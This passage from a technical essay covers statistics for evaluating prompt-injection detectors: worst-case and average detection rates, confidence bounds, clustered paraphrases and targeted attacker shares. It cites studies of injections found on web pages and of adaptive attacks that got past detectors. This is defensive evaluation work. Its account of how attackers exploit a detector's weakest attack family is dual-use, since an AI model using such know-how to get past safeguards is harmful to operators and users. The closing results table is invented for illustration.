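The bias is largest when the families are equally hard. If one family has a true detection rate of 40% and the rest are above 80%, the bias is negligible with 100 attacks per family. Splitting the same attacks into more, smaller families increases the bias. If the evaluator divides the same 1,000 attacks into 50 families of 20, all with a true rate of 80%, the expected value of the lowest measured rate drops to about 58%.

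No formula removes the bias in every case. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator is unbiased for all sets of normal distributions, or for all sets of several other common types of distribution. The available remedies therefore replace this bias with another error.

### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The evaluator can use half of the attacks to find the weakest family and the other half to measure its detection rate. In the example, every family has a true rate of 80%, so the second half gives 80% on average, whichever family is chosen. The estimate is less precise because it uses only 50 attacks, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points.

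This method makes the opposite error when the families differ, because the first half may select the wrong one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat d_{\text{split}}] = \sum_i \Pr(i \text{ selected})\, d_i \;\ge\; d_{\min}.$$

Suppose the detection rate is 75% for one family and 80% for each of the other nine. The weak family scores lowest in the first half of the data only about three times in ten, so the expected result is about 78%, three points too high. The plain minimum over all the data would average about 72.5%, so its bias is smaller here. Van Hasselt proves that this can happen however the evaluator splits the data.

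Swapping the two halves and averaging the results reduces the random error but not the bias. Selecting the weakest family on nine tenths of the data and measuring its detection rate on the remaining tenth, in rotation, makes the selection more reliable, but each measurement then uses very few attacks.

An evaluator who can collect more attacks can get a better estimate by testing in two stages. In the example, the evaluator could test 50 attacks from each family, then use the remaining 500 tests on new attacks from the family with the lowest detection rate in that first stage. The standard error of the final estimate would be only 1.8 points, although the first stage could still pick the wrong family.

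### Confidence bounds over all families

A lower confidence bound is a rate that the true rate is unlikely to fall below. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) and *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, both use Wilson's formula for subgroup rates. The lower bound for family $i$, with $n_i$ attacks, is

$$L_i = \frac{\hat d_i + \dfrac{z^2}{2n_i} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat d_i(1-\hat d_i)}{n_i} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n_i^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n_i}} .$$

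For a single family at 95% confidence, $z$ = 1.645. If the evaluator wants all $k$ bounds to hold simultaneously, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error among them. With ten families, each bound has a 0.5% chance of error, and $z$ rises to 2.576. A family in which the detector caught 74 of 100 attacks then has a lower bound of 61%.

The correction is necessary for statements about every family, such as a list of those that meet a requirement, but not for a lower bound on the minimum alone. The lowest of the ten bounds can exceed the true minimum only if the bound for the weakest family is above that family's true rate, which happens about 5% of the time without correction. The evaluator can therefore use $z$ = 1.645 and report that the worst-case rate is at least 66%.

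An upper bound on the minimum detection rate needs correction because an error in any family's bound can make the lowest bound too low. If ten families have the same true detection rate, the lowest of their uncorrected 95% upper bounds falls below that rate about 40% of the time. The corrected upper bound in the example is 84%.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) computes the lowest estimate, the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit over all groups, without correcting for the number of groups. Of these, only the lowest lower limit can serve as a 95% bound on the minimum. The three values may come from different groups because the limits depend on group size. For example, if a detector catches 9 of 10 attacks in one family and 216 of 300 in another, the uncorrected lower bounds are 65% and 68%, so the smaller family sets the worst-case bound even though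 its measured rate is 18 points higher.

*meval* users can exclude groups below a minimum size, which avoids very wide intervals but can also exclude the weakest family. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) keeps the small groups. Applying the same correction to every group would make the bounds for large groups uselessly wide, because the correction would have to be large enough for the smallest group. The paper therefore weights each group's error by the group's size and finds the correction by resampling the data.

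### Shrinkage for small families

When a family has few attacks, the evaluator can pull its measured rate towards the average $\bar d$ over all families:

$$\tilde d_i = \lambda_i \hat d_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar d, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across families. In the ten-family example $\tau$ is zero, so every estimate becomes the overall average, about 80%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\tau$ from the same noisy rates.

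Small groups are common when evaluators divide data finely. In a diabetes dataset used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half the groups have fewer than 25 people. *Model-based metrics* (2021) finds that sharing information between groups tends to improve estimates most for the smallest ones.

But shrinkage is risky for a worst-case figure. Suppose the average detection rate is 80%, $\tau$ is 10 points, and the detector catches 8 of 20 attacks in a small family. The standard error is 11 points and $\lambda$ is 0.45, so shrinkage raises the family's estimate from 40% to 62%. If the detector really catches only 40% of these attacks, the reported worst case is 22 points too high.

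*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) states the usual goal of minimising the average squared error over all subgroups. A method can do that well and still be badly wrong about one unusual attack family, which is the one an attacker would look for. Shrunken estimates are useful for describing the families in general, but the worst-case figure should come from confidence bounds.

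### Missing and merged families

The lowest measured detection rate will be too high if the evaluation omits the attack family that the detector catches least often. If an evaluator tests 15 of 20 plausible families, chosen at random, there is a 25% chance of missing that family. No confidence interval calculated from the tested families accounts for this.

Merging a weak family with an easier one has the same effect. Biswas's 210 injections in documents divide into seven categories of 30, two with harmful content and five with behaviour overrides. The lowest detection rate depends on which grouping the evaluator uses:

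| Detector | All 210 together | Lowest of two groups | Lowest of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 31.9% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 44.3% | 30.7% | 16.7% |

Both lowest categories are instructions to translate the answer. Some of the drop is probably noise. If all five categories of behaviour override had the same true rate of 30.7%, the lowest measured rate would still average about 21%. It would be 16.7% or lower about 29% of the time, so Prompt Guard 2 may have no special weakness in detecting translation instructions. It would be 10% or lower about 4% of the time, so ProtectAI v2 probably does have this weakness.

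An evaluator should group attacks into families before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could make the minimum detection rate as low as they like by defining families around the missed attacks, or hide families with low detection rates by merging them with others. If the results suggest a new family, the evaluator can test it on new attacks.

### When the detector misses nothing

A detector that misses none of the test attacks may still miss some attacks in use. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent attacks is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

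$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent attacks, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test, its miss rate may still be as high as about 1%. The *Reflex-Guard* filter caught all 60 attacks from one unfamiliar family, but it could still miss nearly 5% of attacks from that family. If a detector catches all 300 attacks from each of several families, the 1% limit also applies to the family with the lowest detection rate.

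The bootstrap, a popular way to calculate confidence intervals, fails when the test results contain no misses. It draws many new samples from those results, with replacement, and measures how much the miss rate varies between them. Since there are no misses to draw, every new sample has a miss rate of zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero.

### Paraphrases and other related attacks

These calculations assume independent attacks, but paraphrases of one attack are not independent. A detector that catches the original will probably catch most of the paraphrases too. If each original appears in $m$ versions, and the results for two versions of the same attack have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ texts give about as much information as

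$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent attacks. Suppose 300 texts consist of 30 originals in ten versions each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent attacks, and the limit after no misses rises from 1% to about 5%. With perfect correlation they are worth 30, and the limit is 9.5%. A test without misses gives no information about the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count only the originals.

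The difference can be extreme in real datasets. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) uses 30 synthetic attacks that combine six types of document with five kinds of instruction. If only the kind of instruction determined whether a detector caught an attack, the set would contain five independent tests, and a perfect score would be compatible with a 45% miss rate. In Fomin's benchmark, 10,114 attacks share one system prompt. If a detector caught them all, treating them as independent would put its miss rate below 0.03%.

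The cluster bootstrap handles related attacks by resampling whole groups:

1. Put all attacks derived from the same original, template or scenario into one cluster.
2. Draw clusters at random with replacement, as many as there are in the test.
3. Keep every attack in each drawn cluster and recalculate the rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each rate as its 95% interval.

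*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, resamples its 90 cases in 10,000 draws. It uses the same draws for every defence, so each comparison between defences is based on the same cases. *MemForm* (2026), which tests attacks on agents' memory, also resamples cases because each one produces several queries. However, its cases come from shared families, so clusters of one case each may still be too small. Shire and Kim keep related texts together when they separate training data from test data, and an evaluator could use similar groups as clusters.

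The number of clusters, such as sessions or scenario families, matters more than the number of texts. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) resamples 20 recorded agent sessions and warns that its intervals leave out uncertainty from training the detector, splitting the data and choosing the attack templates. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which studies social-engineering attacks, resamples 20 scenario families and says its intervals are not guarantees about deployment.

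Bootstrapping the minimum directly would repeat the original bias. In the ten-family example, the measured rates already vary by chance, and resampling adds the same amount of variation again. The average minimum over the resamples is about 71%, compared with 74% in the data and a true value of 80%. It is safer to use the cluster bootstrap to estimate each family's standard error and then calculate the confidence bounds from those estimates.

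### Learning where the detector is weak

The worst subpopulation of a given size is harder to evaluate than a list of families, because the evaluator must first learn which attacks belong to it. Each test attack shows only whether the detector caught it, so the evaluator needs a model to predict $\hat\mu(Z)$, the rate at which the detector misses attacks with attributes $Z$, such as length or language. If the evaluator uses the same attacks to fit the model and to measure the worst subpopulation, chance misses will look like weaknesses.

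Li and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into several parts. They leave out one part, fit the model on the others, and find the cutoff $\hat q$ above which the predicted miss rates are in the worst fraction $\alpha$. On the part they left out, with $\ell_i$ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, they compute

$$\inf_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\operatorname{mean}\big(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta\big)_+ \Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\operatorname{mean}\Big( \mathbf{1}[\hat\mu(Z_i) \ge \hat q]\,\big(\ell_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\big) \Big).$$

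They repeat this for each part and average the results. The first term is the worst-case miss rate if the model's predictions were right, and the second corrects it using the actual misses. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 20% and the part left out contains 1,000 attacks. The model predicts an average miss rate of 30% for the 200 attacks with the highest predicted miss rates, but the detector misses 72 of them, or 36%. The correction adds 6 percentage points, so the estimate for this part is a 36% miss rate, or a 64% detection rate.

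The evaluator may still select some of the wrong attacks. This has little effect on the estimate if the model is nearly right, because most of the mistakes are near the cutoff, where the attacks wrongly included have almost the same miss rates as the ones wrongly left out. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even if the model's own error shrinks more slowly, which makes an ordinary confidence interval possible.

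Subbaswamy and colleagues use nearly the same correction, but their cutoff varies with the attributes that must keep their original distribution. They also estimate the cutoff on the data outside the held-out part, whereas Li and colleagues find the best $\eta$ again on the held-out part. Li and colleagues argue that estimating the cutoff on the other data leaves an uncorrected error and that the published proof is wrong. The formal guarantee is therefore in dispute, though the practical difference may be small because the expression barely changes when $\eta$ is slightly off its best value.

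Neither method works well for very small subpopulations. With 1,000 attacks and $\alpha$ = 5%, the result depends on about 50 attacks. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a model that smooths its predictions can also miss a rare weak spot, which makes the worst case look better than it is. Their theory assumes that predicted losses vary continuously, which is false when only the attack family varies. They suggest adding a little random noise to the predictions in such cases, which introduces a small bias. When there are only a few named families, it is simpler to calculate a confidence bound for each.

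### How far real test sets go

Li and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated samples of 1,000 to 256,000, and Subbaswamy and colleagues used 10,000 patients. Most attack families are much smaller. Biswas's 60 harmful injections are enough to establish that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model does better than ProtectAI v2, whose miss rate has a confidence interval of 53% to 77%, but too few to determine whether Prompt Guard 2 misses one attack in eight or one in three. Estimating its miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 725 independent attacks. Biswas also resampled attacks individually, so the intervals are too narrow if several attacks share an instruction.

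The Deepset test split has 116 prompts. The accuracy of Fomin's probe on them has a 95% interval from about 72% to 86%, so the 2.5-point gap from its held-out accuracy could easily be chance. A detection rate is even less certain because only about 60 of the prompts are attacks. If a detector's true detection rate were 80%, the standard error of the rate measured on those attacks would be about 5 points. The split is therefore too small to rank two good detectors, though it can be used to identify a very poor one.

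Fomin's full datasets are large enough to make the bias of the minimum negligible. The probe's two lowest accuracies, on 400 HarmBench requests and 1,034 multilingual jailbreaks, differ by more than four standard errors if the texts are independent. But adding more texts from the same sources does little to show how the probe would perform on new sources. Fomin's 95% interval for the probe's overall AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats 105,034 texts as independent. An interval for performance on a new dataset would be far wider, because the relevant sample is only 17 datasets.

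## How worst-case figures relate to typical performance

If the plausible set includes the attack mix an operator expects, typical performance cannot be lower than the worst-case detection rate. A detector with a worst-case rate of 40% will therefore catch at least 40% of ordinary attacks on average, provided its threshold and its detection rate for each family stay the same. Typical performance may be much higher. A detector that misses one whole family and catches everything else has a worst-case rate of zero, but if that family makes up 1% of attacks, its typical performance is 99%.

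The possible gap depends on how common the weakest family is. Let $T$ be typical performance, $M$ the lowest rate for any family, and $p$ the weakest family's share of the expected mix. Since the detector can at best catch everything else,

$$T \le 1 - p(1-M).$$

A detector that catches 40% of attacks in tool outputs could still have a typical performance of 97% if they are 5% of the mix. Going the other way, no family can account for more misses than the detector makes in total, so the rate for a family with share $p_i$ satisfies

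$$d_i \ge 1 - \frac{1-T}{p_i}.$$

If a detector's average detection rate is 90%, its rate must be at least 87.5% on an attack family that makes up 80% of attacks and at least 33% on one that makes up 15%. A family that makes up 5% has no guaranteed minimum, because the detector could miss every attack in it and still average 90%.

### When some attackers aim at the weakest family

Most operators probably face a mixture of ordinary attackers and people who know the detector's weakness. Suppose a share $e$ of attacks comes from the weakest family because the attackers chose it for that reason, and the rest follow the ordinary mix. The expected detection rate is then

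$$D(e) = (1-e)\,T + e\,M .$$

This is also the exact worst case over the plausible set in which attackers may replace a fraction $e$ of the ordinary mix with anything they like. Huber used such sets in robust testing.

The formula gives a way to choose between Llama Guard and the Llama judge from Fomin's table. The table below weights the four attack categories equally in the ordinary mix. Its last row shows the optimal random choice from the two-detector game, made anew for each input.

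| Share of targeted attacks | 0% | 25% | 50% | 66% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as judge | 43.2% | 34.2% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 7.1% |
| Llama Guard | 27.6% | 24.5% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| Random choice | 32.8% | 29.7% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 20.7% |

The judge beats Llama Guard until targeted attacks reach about 66% of the total. In general, if detector 1 has the better average and detector 2 the better minimum, they tie at

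$$e^* = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{(T_1 - T_2) + (M_2 - M_1)} .$$

Here that is 15.6/(15.6 + 8.1), or about 66%. An operator who can pick a detector at random for each input should switch from the judge to the random choice earlier, at about 43%, and should never use Llama Guard alone.

The 66% share of targeted attacks at which the two detectors tie depends on the mix of ordinary attacks. If indirect injections make up 40% of ordinary attacks and the other three categories 20% each, the judge's average falls to 36.0% and the detectors tie when targeted attacks are 51% of the total. The harm each attack does matters even more. With the original mix, if a targeted attack that gets through does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, Llama Guard becomes the better choice once targeted attacks exceed 16% of the total.

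The model also assumes that targeted attackers choose a family but send ordinary examples of it. Attackers who search for texts that a detector misses may get past either detector almost every time, as Nasr and colleagues did with most of the defences they tested. If they do, both values of $M$ are close to zero, and the judge is better at almost any $e$, because the two detectors perform differently only on ordinary attacks.

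The ranking of two detectors changes with $e$ only when the one with the better average has the worse minimum. Prompt Guard 2 averages 60.1% over the same categories, with a minimum of 37.3%, so it beats the judge and Llama Guard at every value of $e$.

### Estimating the share of targeted attacks

An operator only needs enough evidence to tell whether $e$ is above or below the crossover, not its precise value. The log of flagged inputs provides some evidence, but it undercounts the attacks that the detector misses most often. If the judge receives 500 jailbreaks and 500 indirect injections, it flags about 300 of the former and 36 of the latter, so indirect injections are half of the attacks received but 11% of the attacks in the log. Dividing each family's count by its detection rate in the test corrects this, as long as the same rates hold for live attacks. They won't if attackers have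 adapted to the detector.

The operator can also have people read a sample of unflagged inputs. This avoids the bias, but if one input in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer would need to read about 10,000 inputs to find one. A second detector of a different kind can reduce the reading by selecting inputs for review, but it will miss some attacks too.

Suppose the corrected logs put the weakest family at a share $s$ of attacks, and its share among untargeted attacks would be $p$. Then $s = e + (1-e)p$, which gives

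$$e = \frac{s-p}{1-p} .$$

If $s$ is 40% and $p$ is 25%, about 20% of attacks are targeted. The operator might estimate $p$ from attacks on organisations that run a different detector, since attackers targeting this one would have no reason to favour the same family there. However, $s$ could still rise because the family became more popular among attackers, even if none of them were targeting the detector.

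A cruder sign is one account sending repeated, slightly altered versions of a flagged text, which suggests that somebody is adapting. An attacker who tests an openly released detector on their own computer leaves no such trace. An agent that can make payments is also worth more effort to attack than one that summarises recipes. Google's threat-intelligence teams expect attackers to weigh the resources an attack needs against its benefits in this way. They note that injection used to be difficult and unreliable, but that more capable AI systems make better targets and automation reduces the resources needed. If they are right, an estimate of $e$ from last year's logs is more likely to be too low than too high.

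### Measures between the average and the minimum

Without any estimate of $e$, an evaluator can still report something less extreme than the minimum. A quantile is the rate that the detector reaches on all but a chosen share of the families. The average over the worst fraction, already familiar as conditional value at risk, looks only at the hardest families. Regret measures how far a detector falls behind the best available one. For Llama Guard and the judge, with equal weights on the four categories, these measures disagree about which is better:

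| Measure | Llama Guard | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.6% | 43.2% |
| Rate reached on all but the weakest quarter | 27.4% | 31.8% |
| Average over the worst half | 21.3% | 19.5% |
| Lowest rate | 15.2% | 7.1% |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 35.0 points | 20.3 points |

The quantile is unaffected by how low the rates below its cut-off are, which is a serious fault when measuring a detector under attack. If the judge's rate on indirect injections fell from 7.1% to zero, the quantile would stay at 31.8%, while the judge's average over the worst half would drop to 15.9%.

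Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a quantile to train image classifiers. Ordinary worst-case training counts an image as a failure if any small permitted change to it causes an error. Robey and colleagues put a probability distribution $\mathfrak{r}$ on the changes $\delta$ and count image $x$ with label $y$ as a failure for classifier $h$ only if

$$\Pr_{\delta \sim \mathfrak{r}}\big[h(x+\delta) \ne y\big] > \rho .$$

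With $\rho$ = 1%, the classifier has to be right on 99% of the changes. For other kinds of loss, they use the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. They argue that worst-case training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images mostly because of a few rare changes. They also show that worst-case training can need arbitrarily many examples in cases where their method needs no more than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method beat every alternative by six percentage points when tested for robustness to 99% of changes.

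They compare this with two other compromises, which replace the maximum loss with a power mean or with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Both move smoothly from the average towards the maximum, but unlike $\rho$, the parameter that controls the movement has no clear meaning.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to paraphrases. Suppose a test has 100 original attacks with 20 paraphrases each. The detector catches all 20 versions of 60 attacks, 19 versions of another 25, and fewer of the remaining 15. It handles 60% of the attacks under the strict rule and 85% with $\rho$ = 5%. The higher figure is reasonable if the variation comes from people copying attacks carelessly, but it is misleading if an attacker can test versions privately, because picking paraphrases at random would find the missed one after about 20 tries on average.

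Regret compares detectors mix by mix. For detector $i$, the largest regret is

$$R_i = \max_{w \in W} \Big[ \max_j D_j(w) - D_i(w) \Big].$$

If $W$ contains every mix, a detector's largest gap to the best detector occurs on a single family, so the evaluator only has to find that family. The judge's largest gap is 20.3 points, behind Llama Guard on indirect injections, while Llama Guard's is 35.0 points, behind the judge on mixed attacks. An operator who wants to keep the largest gap small would pick the judge, even though its minimum is lower.

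An attack family that every detector misses adds nothing to any detector's regret. This is sensible when the only decision is which detector to install, but it would hide the danger from an operator deciding whether to let the agent read email at all. Regret also depends on which detectors are compared. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to the comparison raises the judge's largest regret to 68.2 points and Llama Guard's to 84.8, while Prompt Guard 2's is 19.3.

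### Do good averages come with good minima?

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on 694 texts from three public collections. They tested them on held-back texts from the same collections and in three unfamiliar conditions: harmful requests beside ordinary instructions, injections beside the attack-like harmless prompts of NotInject, and a standard injection benchmark from Qualifire. They also tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner is ProtectAI v2. These are the detection rates for six of the detectors at 5% false alarms, averaged over three random splits of the training collections:

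| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Attack-like harmless texts | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa plus written rules | 96.0% | 58.8% | 44.5% | 30.5% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

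The best detector depends on the test condition. LLM Guard leads on the standard injections but catches almost nothing in the condition with attack-like harmless texts, and nothing there at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best detector also depends on the measure. The simple word-frequency detector comes first in that same condition when a single threshold is fixed in advance and the F1 scores for attacks and harmless texts are averaged.

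Still, the average is a fair guide to the minimum here. Over the three unfamiliar conditions, DeBERTa and the two versions of RoBERTa average 41% to 47%, and none falls below 29%. The other three detectors average 18% to 33%, with minima from 0.3% to 15.5%. The averages rank the detectors in the same order as the minima except among the top three, whose minima are within 1.5 points of one another. Scores on familiar sources are a less reliable guide to the minimum. Sentence embeddings score nine points higher than word frequencies on those sources but have a lower minimum.

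Several features of the test weaken these comparisons. Akinrele and Gowda reset the threshold in each condition to hold false alarms at 5%, which makes every minimum look better. The harmless texts change along with the attacks, so LLM Guard's sharp drop is probably due more to high scores on NotInject's harmless prompts than to unusual attacks. DeBERTa's 60.0% has a standard deviation of 37 points over the three splits. Each familiar-source test contains only 40 harmless texts, so a 5% false-alarm rate is just two texts.

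Evidence from the earlier tests is mixed. In Zou and colleagues' results, the six detectors rank in the same order by average and by lowest detection rate, with two tied at zero. Loose thresholds explain part of that agreement, because a detector that flags a third of harmless texts will tend to have both a high average and a high minimum. Llama Guard and the judge, which have similar false-alarm rates, rank in opposite orders on the two measures. A detector with a much higher average therefore probably has a higher minimum too, but a small lead on the average is little evidence of one. This holds only for attacks that resemble those in the test. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that none of 14 openly available detectors could reliably catch a new kind of attack without far more computing time.

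### Attacks observed on the open web

Estimating typical performance also requires knowing the actual mix of attacks, and there is little evidence on that. The most detailed count covers web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two services that scan internet servers. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and, after checking the matches semi-manually, found 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). In the archive alone, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

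The mix looks different depending on whether one counts injections or hosts. The categories overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Share of injections | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the AI system | 58% | 91% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 27% | 88% |
| Identifying AI visitors | 20% | 12% |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 17% | 6% |
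| Manipulating reputation | 10% | 7% |
| Stealing data | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The mix that a particular agent would encounter differs from both columns and depends on which pages its users visit and which parts of a page the application passes on. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites. About half of the injections are in response headers, technical fields that browsers don't display, so an application that extracts only the visible text would never receive them.

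It is debatable whether all of these texts count as attacks, since some, such as a photographer's instruction to AI crawlers to leave a portfolio alone, are not meant to harm anyone. Most of the texts also fail. In 5,200 runs, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs (1.6%), and the highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. A detector with a high detection rate on this mix might therefore prevent very little harm.

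The injections also reuse templates heavily, and 54 of the 363 templates account for 95% of the injections. A detector that recognised only those 54 would have a typical performance of 95% on this collection but would miss every injection from the other 309.

So much copying suggests that few page authors write for a particular detector, which most of them could not identify anyway. Targeted attacks are therefore probably a small share of the attacks on ordinary web pages. But the method was likely to miss them, because a search for known phrases does not find new or disguised ones, the archive has little from behind logins, and a hostile site can show its injection only to chosen AI agents.

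Google's teams also searched Common Crawl for known prompt-injection patterns. A Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. The teams found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away and harmless guidance for AI summaries. Attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the increase is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

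*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious attempts, including some to make unauthorised payments and delete databases. One scam advertisement carried 24 injections meant to get it past an automated reviewer. Its author evidently used more than one technique, though the team knew of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and its researchers had reason to pick striking cases, so the examples are evidence that serious attempts exist, but not of how common they are.

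All of this concerns web pages. Operators of email assistants or coding agents can't assume the same mix, and it will change in any case. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that nobody solves this problem once and moves on. Until better measurements exist, an evaluator should compute typical performance under two or three named mixes and report the results for each, so that readers can see whether the choice of mix changes the ranking of detectors.

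### Which figure to put first

The argument for leading with the worst case is that attackers choose what to send. The software developer Simon Willison writes that in security "a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. Rare attacks also become common, because once somebody publishes one that works, people with no skill can copy it. If the targeted share rises from 5% to 50%, the judge's detection rate falls from 41% to 25%, and Llama Guard's only from 27% to 21%.

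Willison's conclusion is too strong for many applications. It fits an assistant that holds valuable secrets and faces a persistent attacker. But a shopping assistant that reads thousands of pages with copied injections gets substantial protection from a filter that stops 99% of them, even if an expert could get through. The web measurements suggest that this situation is common, which is the best argument for reporting average performance first.

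Usability is the other argument for the average. Robey and colleagues note that training against the worst case can make a classifier less accurate on normal inputs. An operator who picks a detector for its worst-case score may also end up with more interrupted tasks. PIGuard, the detector that best withstood Nasr and colleagues' search, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that one agent completed. This is a reason not to design for the worst case regardless of the effect on ordinary use, but a much weaker reason not to report it, because an operator can read a worst-case figure and still choose the detector with the better average.

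A typical-performance figure is wrong if the evaluator misjudged the mix of attacks, and nobody may notice the error because missed attacks don't appear in the logs. A worst-case figure holds for every mix in the plausible set, but it may be far below the performance an operator will see. A public benchmark should report the worst case first, with typical performance beside it, because its users face very different attackers and its publishers can't know each user's mix. A company choosing a detector for its own low-stakes service can reasonably rely on average performance if it has a year of reviewed traffic from which to estimate the mix.

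### A specimen results table

The results below are invented for the hypothetical detector in the three-family example. They assume 600 independent typed attacks and 400 in each of the other families. The budget test has 200 cases. As in Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attack succeeds if it gets past both the detector and the model.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, fixed on separate data | 0.62 | – |
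| False alarms, 10,000 ordinary requests | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| False alarms, 1,000 security questions | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| Detection, typed attacks | 95% | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| Detection, emails | 80% | 74.8% to 84.3% |
| Detection, tool outputs | 40% | 34.3% to 46.0% |
| Typical performance (80/15/5 mix) | 90% | 88.5% to 91.5% |
| One attack in five aimed at the weakest family | 80% | 78.3% to 81.7% |
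| Worst case, no family above 50% | 60% | 56.9% to 63.1% |
| Worst case, any mix of the three families | 40% | 34.3% to 46.0% |
| Attacker success within 1 query | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| Attacker success within 10 queries | 35% | 28.7% to 41.8% |
| Attacker success within 100 queries | 65% | 58.2% to 71.3% |
| Attacker success within 800 queries | 78% | 71.8% to 83.2% |

The three family intervals use the Bonferroni correction, and the interval for the unrestricted worst case follows from them. The other intervals are valid individually, but not jointly. The interval for the capped worst case is calculated by taking emails and tool outputs as the two weakest families, which is safe here because typed attacks score much higher. If the families had similar rates, the evaluator would have to allow for the chance of picking the wrong two.

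A short note under the table should give the detector's version, the source of the expected mix, the attacks the evaluator excluded as implausible or invalid, and what the attacker could see after each query. In this example, the attacker saw the detector's score. An operator who hides the score and locks accounts after a few flags would look at the rows for 1 and 10 queries, unless anyone can download the detector.
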